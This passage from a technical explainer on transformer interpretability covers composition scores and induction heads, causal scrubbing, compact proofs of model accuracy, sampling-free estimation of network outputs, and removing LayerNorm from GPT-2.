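where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The Q-composition score uses the transpose of W_QK^h2 in its place, and the V-composition score uses W_OV^h2. If each matrix had only one direction to read from and one to write to, the score would be the cosine of the angle between the direction the first head writes and the direction the second head reads, ignoring the sign. A score of 0 means the second head can't read anything the first one wrote. Random matrices in a stream of 768 dimensions score about 0.04, and Elhage and colleagues subtract this baseline.

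In their model, the only significant composition appeared to be K-composition between a single first-layer head, which mostly attended to the previous token, and several second-layer heads, which were the induction heads. Most other heads seemed to take no part in composition, so one could treat them as a larger collection of skip-trigram heads.

They then tested the induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. At each repeated token, the heads attended to the token that had followed its previous occurrence, as the theory predicts. This is strong evidence about what the heads do, because the model can't use what it learned about English to predict random tokens.

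To check how the induction heads work, Elhage and colleagues applied their eigenvalue test for copying to each head's OV circuit, which should copy tokens, and its K-composition term, which should match each token with itself. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both. The researchers had chosen these heads for their large K-composition, but that doesn't make the argument circular, since a large matrix can just as easily have negative eigenvalues. The K-composition result is more telling, because most heads in the one-layer model also had OV circuits with positive eigenvalues.

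The resulting explanation is short and holds on inputs very unlike the training data, but no one could compute the model's logits from it. The one-layer tables are much longer, but they can be used to compute a one-layer model's logits.

### A correction to the explanation

The diagram of these composition scores was the one affected by the norm error that Elhage and colleagues later corrected. Their software had moved a factor from one end of a product of four matrices to the other:

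```
intended:   ‖W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V‖
computed:   ‖W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T‖   or   ‖W_V W_Q^T W_K W_O‖
```

W_Q and W_K belong to the second-layer head, and W_O and W_V to the first-layer head. In the faulty versions, W_V multiplies W_Q^T, so the result is large only if the first head moves the same kind of information that the second head uses for its queries. Induction requires this match because an induction head compares a copy of x with x. The researchers had accidentally built a sensitive detector for induction that filtered out other kinds of composition.

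The corrected diagram shows more composition overall, but K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that induction heads in other models often use more complicated circuits than the minimal one.

The correction didn't change what the researchers had said about the previous-token head and the induction heads. Their mistake was claiming that no other composition was taking place. Their other tests couldn't have revealed this, because an induction head that also receives information from another first-layer head can still find its place in a random sequence and still have positive eigenvalues. The path expansion was exact, but that didn't prevent the mistake. Its 169 score terms included the missing composition,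 which the researchers had set aside because of a faulty number.

So when someone presents a finished explanation, we should ask for separate evidence that the parts it leaves out don't matter. A clean diagram isn't such evidence. Here, the diagram was clean partly because of the bug. (Other researchers later used causal scrubbing to characterize induction heads more rigorously.)

Even "the previous-token head" may be a simplification in other models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* examines a small language model in which most heads in one layer seem at least weakly involved in attending to the previous token. These heads overlap little in what they read or write, so an explanation that included only the strongest would leave out some of the information that reaches later layers.

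### Removing paths by length

A direct way to find out whether some terms matter is to remove them and measure the loss. This is awkward for virtual heads, since they exist only in the expanded equations and there is no activation to set to zero. Each one might also be too small to notice while all 144 together make a difference. Elhage and colleagues found a way to remove all paths above a given length by running the model several times on the same text:

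```
run    outputs the heads add to the stream    terms in the logits
1      their normal outputs                   all of them
2      none                                   direct path
3      those saved in run 2                   direct path, single heads
4      those saved in run 3                   direct path, single heads, pairs
```

The first run records the attention patterns, and the later runs force every head to use them. In run 2, the algorithm saves each head's output instead of adding it to the stream, so every head reads only the embeddings. In run 3, the algorithm adds these saved outputs, which gives the single-head terms without any pairs. During run 3, the second-layer heads also read what the first-layer heads have added, so the outputs they compute for run 4 include the pairs.

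The drop in loss from one run to the next shows how much the longer paths help. For a 12-layer model, 14 runs are enough to measure the effect of every path length, although the expansion has trillions of terms.

In the ablation of the two-layer model, virtual heads reduced the loss only slightly. The second-layer terms were the single-head terms most worth studying. The ablation doesn't depend on the faulty composition scores, so it still supports leaving virtual heads out of the explanation of this model. But it measures average loss, so a virtual head could matter on rare texts.

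Despite this result, the second layer still depends on the first. An induction head counts as a single-head term because its output goes straight to the logits, but its attention pattern depends on the previous-token head. The algorithm keeps all Q- and K-composition in place by forcing the recorded patterns. Elhage and colleagues mention that variants of the algorithm could isolate those kinds of composition too.

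*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) makes a similar cut in a two-layer model trained on an in-context learning task. It removes the direct route from the first layer's heads to the output while holding the second layer's attention patterns and values fixed. Accuracy falls from 99.99% to 99.98%. Earlier in training, the first layer's heads had helped reduce the loss directly, perhaps through skip-trigrams, but by the end they were useful almost entirely for what they supplied to the second layer.

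### Why one layer is not enough

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer model would need to be very large to perform induction, whatever method it used. If the model has h heads with m dimensions each and computes with p bits of precision, hmp must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text.

Their proof turns the task into a game. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. She can send Bob a single message. In the worst case, the message needs at least k bits, since she can't leave anything out. Now put Alice's bits in every second position of a text, with Bob's symbols in between. Bob writes a question mark just before the bit he wants and a 0 before all the others, and ends the text with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob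 wants the second, the text is

```
0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?
```

A model that performs induction finds the earlier question mark and outputs the bit after it, which answers Bob's question. But in a one-layer model, the score of each of Alice's bits depends on the bit, its position and the final question mark, not on the symbol Bob put before it. Alice can therefore compute her bits' contribution to each head's output without knowing Bob's choice. For each head, she needs to send only the weighted average of her bits' value vectors and their total weight. Bob adds the contributions of his own symbols and gets the answer. Alice's message has roughly hmp bits, so hmp can't be much smaller than k.

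K-composition removes the obstacle by copying Bob's symbol into the key of the bit that follows it. Two layers are then enough, with a fixed number of heads and dimensions and precision that grows only logarithmically with the text's length. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends this result to induction heads that match several preceding tokens instead of one.

The theorem covers models with an MLP layer after the attention layer, because it allows any function to be applied to the attention layer's output. But it mostly constrains models that process long texts. At 16 bits per number, 12 heads with 64-entry values can pass on about 12,000 bits, while a text of 2,048 tokens in the format above contains only about 1,000 of Alice's bits. So the theorem as stated doesn't rule out induction in the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues trained.

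Experiments suggest that one-layer models also fail to learn induction at smaller scales. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained attention-only models on random sequences of 64 tokens that contained a repeated segment. A one-layer model learned only which tokens were common. A two-layer model with one head per layer did the same at first, but after about 2,000 training steps it suddenly learned to copy the repeated segment, and it could do so even when the segments were longer than in training and the tokens came from a different distribution.

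At the same time, large diagonal entries appeared in the product of the second layer's W_QK and the first layer's W_OV. Individual entries in stream coordinates usually mean little because they change under rotation, but a multiple of the identity matrix does not change. Such a matrix makes the second head attend to positions where the vector moved by the first head matches the vector at the current position.

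### Composition in larger models

Song and colleagues found the same diagonal structure between previous-token heads and induction heads in GPT-2 and in several models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. The leading induction heads were also partly interchangeable. Swapping their W_QK matrices with one another only mildly reduced the probability of correct copying, but replacing them with matrices from other heads reduced it greatly.

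The heads seem to communicate through a shared subspace, which in GPT-2 takes up 50 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. When Song and colleagues edited a quarter of all the heads so that their attention scores ignored this subspace, copying accuracy fell sharply. When they let those heads use only the subspace, accuracy fell just a little. A diagram that connects individual heads may therefore be too detailed for copying, since it matters only that some head writes to the subspace and another reads from it.

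Finding connections without knowing where to look is harder. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) computed composition scores for GPT-2 small and found them noisy. Heads that earlier work had shown to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. The paper focused on a known circuit that completes sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". In this circuit, "inhibition" heads make a later "mover" head attend less to John, so that it copies Mary.

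Merullo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 components and scored each component separately. In one inhibition head, a single component's score for composition with the mover head was five standard deviations above the average. Deleting the top component in an inhibition head generally weakened that head's effect on the mover head's attention by 7 to 14%. Starting with one such component, they recovered much of the circuit using only the weights.

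The method found Q- and V-composition but missed the K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head, which is the connection Elhage and colleagues had applied the score to. This is probably because the inhibition heads only signal which of two names to avoid, and one direction can carry that signal. An induction head has to recognize any token in the vocabulary, which takes many directions, so no single component stands out.

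Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, trace part of the problem to the composition score itself, which gives most weight to a matrix's strongest directions. If two heads share a 64-dimensional subspace and use all its directions equally, they score only 0.125. If they share one dominant direction, they can score close to 1. Their alternative ignores strength and measures how far the subspaces overlap:

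```
PK = cos² θ_1 + cos² θ_2 + ... + cos² θ_64
```

Here θ are the angles between the best-matching pairs of directions, so PK is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. In a two-layer attention-only model, PK was high only between the strongest induction head and two previous-token heads. The composition score identified only one of these two pairs. PK also revealed links from previous-token heads to induction heads in GPT-2 small, as one would expect if these connections use many directions.

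PK is still far from reliable. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and checked how often heads with a known role came near the top. The average precision was about 0.40 for PK and 0.27 for the composition score, compared with about 0.25 for random choice, since 36 of the 144 heads have a known role. Some of the apparent errors may be real connections that nobody has studied yet, because the list of roles comes from work on a single task. But PK also misses some known connections, and it can't show which tokens make two heads interact.

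Newer models that use rotary position embeddings have no single W_QK matrix from which to compute a Q- or K-composition score. In most models, other layers also lie between the two heads and change the first head's output. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) adjusts for this by estimating from a corpus how the intervening layers transform a head's output on average. The resulting score is more realistic but no longer comes from the weights alone.

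Other methods trace composition on particular texts. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) estimates how much each earlier head changes a later head's attention score for a given pair of tokens. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranks the inputs to known heads in GPT-2 small and finds a previous-token head among the key-side inputs to an induction head in 98% of its tests. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds a feature-by-feature account of attention scores to attribution graphs. All three avoid listing every possible path, but each trace covers only the text it was computed on.

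## Testing an explanation by substitution and by proof

Elhage and colleagues ran several tests of their explanation of induction heads, but none could have shown that it was incomplete. Researchers have since developed two general procedures that penalize an explanation for omissions. The first replaces everything the explanation treats as irrelevant and measures how much worse the model performs. The second uses the explanation to prove that the model's accuracy is at least a certain level.

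### Swapping what should not matter

The first procedure, from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), requires researchers to state their explanation as a graph. They first draw the model as a graph of computations, each taking the results of earlier ones as input. They may redraw this graph in any way that leaves the output the same on every input, for example by splitting the residual stream into one term per head. Then they draw a second graph, usually much smaller, of what they think the model computes, and match each of its nodes to a node in the model. Under their hypothesis, any unmatched nodes in the model are irrelevant.

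Take a model that reads three numbers and answers true or false. The hypothesis is that node A checks whether the first number is above 3, node B checks whether the second is above 3, and node D reports whether either check succeeded. The third number and a further node, C, don't matter. If this is right, A's activation on one input should work just as well on any other input whose first number is also above 3. Causal scrubbing makes as many swaps of this kind as the hypothesis allows, all at once:

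1. Draw an input from the dataset, such as (5, 6, 7), and keep its correct answer.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. D should matter only through its result, which is true here, so draw another input for which it is also true, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. To compute D, find activations for A, B and C. In (8, 0, 4), the first number is above 3 and the second isn't. So take A from any input that passes the first check, such as (4, 1, 9), and B from any that fails the second, such as (2, 3, 5). Take C from an input drawn at random.
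4. Continue back to the numbers themselves. A should depend only on the first number, so feed it random values for the other two, and treat B in the same way.
5. Run the model on this patchwork and compare its output with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7). Repeat many times and average the loss.

Researchers had more often tested a component by setting its activations to zero or to their average. Redwood Research argues that these tests don't match the usual claim that a component carries no relevant information about the current input. Later layers may still rely on the component's values staying in their normal range. Replacing its activation with one from another input keeps the values in that range and removes only their connection to the current input.

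The score compares three losses. Suppose the model has a loss of 3.0, the swaps raise it to 3.2, and completely scrambling the connection between inputs and predictions would raise it to 4.0:

```
loss recovered = (scrambled - scrubbed) / (scrambled - model)
               = (4.0 - 3.2) / (4.0 - 3.0)
               = 80%
```

More specific hypotheses allow more swaps, so they are harder to satisfy. Redwood Research tested three claims about a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Testing the first claim, about which heads matter, recovered 88% of the loss when combined with the second claim, 84% with the third, and 72% with both. A single run of the test of all three claims could mix activations from up to 51 different inputs.

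### The simple account of induction heads

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* is the most informative application of causal scrubbing to attention-only models. It examines a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, including two induction heads in the second layer. For example, the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so once the name has appeared, these heads should predict "ley" when "urs" appears again.

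The researchers measured the loss only at tokens after which induction tends to be useful. When they ran the induction heads on an unrelated text and left the rest of the model unchanged, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. They scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 difference it recovered.

They first tested the simple account, in which the queries and values of an induction head come from token embeddings alone, and its keys come only from what the previous-token head copies from one position back. They scrubbed the inputs to the queries, keys and values separately and then together:

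| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Describe three of those heads more exactly, and scrub the fourth again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
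| 5. Allow for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple account recovers only about a third of the loss. One reason is that first-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which adds a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. The induction heads seem to use this copy as well as the original embedding. The first refinement includes the average amount of this attention, but not how it varies from text to text.

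The second refinement lets the heads match more than one token. In the Dursley example, both "D" and "urs" match the earlier occurrence, which is better evidence for "ley" than "urs" alone.

The third refinement covers first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. A head at "Democratic" attends to the earlier occurrences of "Democratic", whose positions differ between texts, so swapping in an attention pattern from another text disrupts the head. Leaving these heads unchanged recovers most of the remaining loss but explains little about them. The fourth refinement treats each one as a head that attends only to the current token. Both kinds of head move the same content, because every copy of a token has the same embedding. Treating the three heads this way in the queries barely increases the loss.

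The last refinement concerns the previous-token head, which doesn't always attend to the previous token. For example, the tokenizer splits some apostrophes into two tokens, and at the "ve" of "I've" the head skips both and attends to "I". The head also behaves unusually after "a" and "an", and at full stops and the word "to". The researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical groups and allowed swaps only within each group.

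This result agrees with the later correction by Elhage and colleagues, which added a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. It doesn't refute their original explanation, because it concerns a different model. The simple account is qualitatively correct about where the induction heads attend, but it misses most of what makes them useful. When the researchers described the experiment to some of the people who wrote an earlier paper on induction heads, they guessed the score roughly correctly, so specialists apparently knew the account was incomplete.

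### What a high score leaves open

An explanation's percentage score depends on which loss counts as 0%. In the induction study, that was the loss when only the induction heads were run on the wrong text. If the researchers had instead scrambled the whole model, and this had raised the loss to, say, 5, the simple account would have scored 99%, because it leaves the loss at about 0.194.

The parentheses study has the opposite problem. It sets 0% recovered at the model's loss on shuffled answers, which is very high because the model is nearly always certain. The combined hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss, but the scrubbed model still had a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings in the dataset are balanced, so a model that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of only 0.57.

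Interpreting a score also requires looking at the hypothesis. The hypothesis that everything in the model matters allows only swaps that change nothing, so it recovers 100% without explaining anything. The researchers therefore preferred their fourth refinement to their third, even though the fourth scored lower.

Even a specific hypothesis with a high score can be wrong. The procedure can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, so a detector for one can pass as a detector for the other. It also can't test a swap if the dataset has no suitable input for it. Olah's worry about narrow distributions applies to the induction study, which used selected tokens. The researchers report lower scores when they evaluate on all tokens.

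A hypothesis can also score well because its omissions cancel out. Suppose a model uses a rule of thumb and has other heads that suppress the rule where it doesn't apply. On texts where the rule works, those heads only raise the loss. If a hypothesis leaves them out, scrubbing removes their interference and might lower the loss by 0.1. If the hypothesis also leaves out a useful component, and scrubbing that component raises the loss by 0.1, the two changes cancel and the score is 100%. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add whichever details to the hypothesis change the score most. This would expose a hypothesis that had left out something important.

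Causal scrubbing only compares the model with altered versions of itself, so it never checks the output that the explanation predicts. Méloux and colleagues did check this in the second search they ran on their XOR networks, by making matching changes in the algorithm and the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop the theory behind such tests in *Causal Abstraction*.

A few months after the work came out, one of its authors admitted to being "pretty confused" about what the scores mean. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but a lower score could mean that it was mostly right or that it was too incomplete to be useful. Shlegeris, another author, later called the main contribution a set of negative results. These results helped persuade Redwood Research to stop working on interpretability. He still considers the score the most reasonable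 measure of how much an explanation covers, but doubts that anyone will produce very faithful explanations of anything larger than toy models.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Causal scrubbing samples swaps from a dataset, so it can miss rare failures, whereas a proof covers every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) convert explanations into guaranteed lower bounds on a model's accuracy. They judge an explanation by how close the bound is to the true accuracy and how much computation the proof requires.

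Gross and colleagues trained 151 models, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention layer with a single head, a 32-dimensional residual stream, and no MLP layer, normalization or biases. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

Gross and colleagues read the models' tables and found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number gets by about 3.4, almost regardless of the number the head attends from. In the OV table, nearly every number raises its own logit most, on average by about 22 more than any other logit. The exceptions are numbers up to about 6, and only about 0.01% of lists have a maximum that small.

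On these average figures, the model succeeds even on the list 41, 41, 42, 41. The 42 gets about 53% of the attention against 47% for the three 41s together, so its logit leads by about 1.5. That lead is small enough that effects the explanation ignores, such as the direct path, can matter.

One can prove the exact accuracy without any of this by running the model on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible lists, which takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. For lists of 20 numbers, it would take 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3.

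A shorter proof has two parts. One is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation on the weights never gives a number above the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The other is the record of running that calculation on a particular model. The explanation guides the choice of calculation, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the explanation being true. If a head attended to the smallest number instead, the same calculation would still give a valid bound, only a uselessly low one. A wrong explanation can therefore fail this test but can't produce a false guarantee. (Gross and colleagues treat the weights as exact real numbers and leave the effects of computer rounding for later work.)

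### Checking fewer lists

The first shortcut uses the separation into paths. The model can fail on the list 10, 25, 42, 17 only if the other numbers draw too much attention away from 42 or raise the wrong logits. Gross and colleagues prove that, for one-layer attention-only models, a mixture of these distractors is no harder than the worst case with only one of them. So if the model is right on 10, 10, 42, 17, on 25, 25, 42, 17, and on the few other lists that combine these numbers in the same way, it must also be right on the original list.

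The proof therefore only has to cover the largest number, the last number and one other, which gives at most 64^3, or about 262,000, combinations, with a few variants of each. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3% using about 2^25 operations, while the exhaustive check needs about four million times as many.

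This answers part of Shlegeris's objection to the tables, because for this task a proof can account for competition for attention without checking every combination of tokens. The same method gave bounds of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% for lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, in under two minutes.

To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues had to use more of the explanation. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so a proof can treat them as a group and assume that each one harms the output as much as the worst of them could. The proof counts the model as wrong on any list where another number comes too close to the largest. These sub-cubic proofs examine pairs of numbers instead of triples.

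Assuming the worst about several parts separately can waste much of the bound. Suppose one part of the model contributes 10 when the largest number is x and 0 when it is y, while another contributes between 0 and 1 for x and between 10 and 11 for y. The total is never below 10. But if we take the minimum of each part separately, we get 0 + 0 = 0, because we have paired the first part's value for y with the second part's value for x. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the second part's average for each number into the first part:

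```
                             x        y
first part                  10        0
average of second part       0.5     10.5
sum                         10.5     10.5
remaining variation        ±0.5     ±0.5       lower bound: 10.5 - 0.5 = 10
```

This technique alone raised the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2%. Another technique uses the fact that only differences between logits affect the prediction. Using it when approximating the direct path raised the accuracy that Gross and colleagues could guarantee from 0.0003% to 63.3%.

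### The trade-off between length and accuracy

Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Some of the main ones, averaged over the 151 models, were:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 99.92% | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, approximating the QK table | 67.5% | 2^22 | 2^12 |
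| Sub-cubic, without multiplying out the QK matrices | 31.6% | 2^21 | 2^12 |

The last column counts the numbers that the proof has to look up because the explanation doesn't predict them. The exhaustive check treats the model as an arbitrary assignment of 64 logits to each of 2^24 lists, or 2^30 numbers in total. The cubic proof needs only the entries of the tables. By this measure, multiplying out the weights removes nearly all the unknowns, and finding that the head attends by size removes comparatively few more.

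The bounds also depend on how well the explanation fits the model. If attention depended only on the size of the attended number, the QK table would have rank one. In the trained models, its largest singular value is around 620 times the next, but the ratio varies between models. Among proofs that treat the table as having rank one, the bound was generally tighter for models whose tables were closer to rank one, even though the proofs required the same amount of computation.

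A low bound is harder to interpret. A bound of 35% could result from either a gap in the explanation or a loose proof, since the averaging technique doubled the guarantee without changing the explanation of the model. Accuracy is also a coarse target, because a guarantee that the largest number gets the highest logit doesn't establish the values of the other logits.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs as a test of explanations obtained by any method, because a shorter proof indicates a simpler explanation and a tighter bound indicates a more accurate one. They say the field lacks a definition of simplicity, and proof length is a workable substitute. It favours explanations that make a model easy to check, which may not be the ones a person finds easy to remember.

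The test has also helped compare rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) re-examines the group-theory models that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had explained in conflicting ways. It argues that neither account fully explains the models, and offers a new one that yields tighter bounds from shorter proofs. The bounds are close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of the models but not for the rest, so the new account may be incomplete or inapplicable there. The group-theory models include MLP layers, which require other proof techniques.

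All these proofs took a lot of manual work. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes writing the proof by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. It proposes building proofs from a crosscoder, a separately trained network that represents the activations of several layers with one shared set of features. The idea is that a proof could then follow the same features from layer to layer.

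### Why the OV part stayed long

Gross and colleagues could shorten their treatment of the QK table because it is nearly rank one. A single direction, the size of the attended number, accounts for almost all of it. They found no such shortcut for the OV table, and every sub-cubic proof still multiplies out that table's matrices in full, which takes 64 × 64 × 32, or about 131,000, multiplications.

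The difference arises because one table ranks numbers by size, which a head can do by placing them along one line, while the other copies numbers, which requires keeping all 64 distinct. A perfect copying table would have rank 64, but this one passes through only 32 dimensions, so its representations of the numbers must overlap somewhat. Keeping only a few directions would merge numbers that the model has to keep apart.

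Gross and colleagues suspect that they couldn't shorten this part because they don't understand how the model copies through so few dimensions. They know the diagonal entries are large only because they computed them. "The head copies" summarizes the table well but doesn't explain why the matrices produce it. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* likewise leaves the OV circuit of one of its models for future work.

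### How small errors grow in a proof

Multiplying out the matrices also prevents what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. The QK table is the product of four matrices: the embeddings, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embeddings again. Approximating the finished table by a single direction causes little error. When Gross and colleagues instead approximated each of the four matrices first and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound grew by orders of magnitude and the accuracy bound became trivial.

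For example, with 32 dimensions, each entry of the table is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32, or 32,768, products. Suppose the leftover parts of the matrices make each product 0.001 in size, with a random sign. Most of them cancel, so the typical total is 0.001 times the square root of 32,768, or about 0.18. But a proof that uses only the sizes has to allow for all the signs agreeing, which gives about 33, over 180 times the typical total, for a single table in a one-layer model.

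Proving a tighter bound requires a reason why the signs don't agree. Computing the actual sum would provide one, but that would mean multiplying out the matrices, which the shorter proof was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short reason a person could understand, and that the errors cancel only because nothing makes their signs agree.

Someone could identify every pattern a network had learned and still fail to prove much about the network, because the rest of the weights could in principle combine to counteract those patterns. If a complete explanation must include a proof, it has to account for all the noise in those weights too, and it may then be nearly as long as the model.

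### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has been developing such estimates. In 2022, Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed assuming that quantities are independent until someone points out a connection between them, then revising the estimate.

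Suppose z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One neuron computes ReLU(z), another computes ReLU(−z), and the next layer adds them. We can estimate the variance of the sum without running the network:

```
mean of each neuron                        0.40
variance of each neuron                    0.34
variance of the sum, if independent        0.34 + 0.34           =  0.68
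correction, since one is always zero       2 × (0 - 0.40 × 0.40)  = -0.32
corrected variance                                                  0.36
```

The first estimate is too high because the neurons are never active together, and we can correct it once we notice this. The random errors in the QK example have no connection to notice, so the estimate stays at about 0.18 and we don't have to account for the worst case of 33. Unlike a proof, such an estimate can turn out to be wrong when someone finds a connection that it left out.

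In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more concrete goal, described in its *Competing with sampling* as outperforming random sampling. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. ARC conjectures that whenever sampling can estimate a quantity, some method that works from the network's structure can do so at least as well. It calls this the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, the record of a talk on this research, suggests that the principle could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. An explanation would be good if it let us predict the model's behaviour with less computation than running the model.

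The advantage should be greatest for rare events. A million samples are too few to reliably estimate the probability of something that happens once in a billion inputs, such as a failure or the trigger of a backdoor. A calculation from the weights doesn't require the event to appear in a sample.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported its clearest success in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) considers MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Its method carries the means, variances and higher-order statistical relationships between neurons from each layer to the next, without running the network on any input. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which gives results for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation,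 and sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth as much. It did even better at estimating rare outputs.

These networks are untrained, so all their weights are noise of the kind that the shorter proofs could not handle. The result shows that one can estimate the effect of such noise through several layers without assuming the worst case. It doesn't show that the method can handle what training adds. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes extending the method to trained networks as the next step and as essential for practical use. One proposal is to treat a trained network's weights as random draws from a more structured distribution. That distribution would contain what the network had learned, so finding it would be much of the work of explaining the network.

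The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *AlgZoo* gives an idea of how hard this is. It presents trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters as test cases for explanation, and proposes a numerical definition of full understanding based on surprise. If a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and we have no explanation, its success is as surprising as 100 heads in a row, or 100 bits. An explanation reduces this surprise, but any details it assumes without explaining add to the total. ARC considers a model fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select it.

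This definition is stricter than matching the accuracy of sampling, and it doesn't require that a person can follow the explanation. ARC generally regards matching sampling as the easier goal, but would still consider doing so "a major research breakthrough" for most of the larger models in the collection, including one with only 432 parameters.

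## Where multiplying weights stops: normalization and MLP layers

Gross and colleagues could multiply out their models completely because they had neither normalization nor MLP layers. An ordinary transformer has both. MLP layers are a much bigger problem than normalization, which complicates the tables but leaves them mostly usable.

### What normalization leaves behind

Every step of LayerNorm can be folded into the neighbouring matrices except the division by σ, the standard deviation of the stream vector's entries. The model has to recompute σ at every position of every text.

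This does little harm in a one-layer attention-only model. The heads read the stream before any layer has written to it, so σ depends only on the token at that position (if position vectors stay out of the stream, as in the models of Elhage and colleagues). We can therefore normalize each token's embedding once, in advance, and build the heads' tables from the result. Call the matrix of normalized embeddings N_E. The normalization before the unembedding then divides everything at position i by one number. Leaving out biases,

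```
logits_i = (1/σ_i) [ W_U W_E t_i  +  Σ_h Σ_j≤i A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h N_E) t_j ]
```

The tables still determine which token gets the highest logit, but that token's probability also depends on σ_i, which is computed from the sum of everything in the residual stream.

In the second layer, the heads read a stream that the first layer has changed, so σ depends on the rest of the text. Elhage and colleagues treat each normalization as a variable weight on all the paths that go through it. This makes paths through different layers harder to compare. Suppose the weight products give two paths the same entry of 3 for "table". If the first path goes through a normalization with a σ of 2 and the second through one with a σ of 6, they contribute 1.5 and 0.5, but on another text the second path could contribute more.

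A component can also affect the prediction through σ alone. Take a stream with two dimensions and a normalization that simply divides by the vector's length. One token's logit is the first coordinate and another's is the negative of the first coordinate:

```
                               stream     length    logits
without the component          (3, 0)       3       1.0, -1.0
the component adds (0, 4)      (3, 4)       5       0.6, -0.6
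```

The component writes nothing in the direction that the unembedding reads, so a table would list its effect as zero, even though it makes the model's predictions less certain.

Researchers usually avoid this problem by recording σ on one run and treating it as a constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the resulting error in GPT-2 Small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They compared each attention head's estimated effect on the correct token's logit with the effect of actually subtracting the head's output before the last normalization. On average, the estimates were off by 49% of the size of the true effect. This comparison involves only the last normalization, so even the shortest paths to the logits are affected.

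### GPT-2 without normalization

Batch normalization, a related technique, would avoid this problem. After training, it uses fixed estimates of the mean and variance, so it folds completely into the neighbouring matrices. Elhage and colleagues suggested training transformers with it, but it performs worse than LayerNorm in language models.

The alternative is to remove normalization from a model already trained with it. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) did this for GPT-2 Small by continuing its training on 500 million tokens, a fraction of the original data. Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replace σ with its average value, which makes the operation linear. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they replace one normalization at a time, training for a while before the next.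 They start with the inputs to the MLP layers, continue with the inputs to the attention heads, and finish with the normalization before the unembedding. An extra penalty during training keeps σ similar across positions, so that the average is a good substitute.

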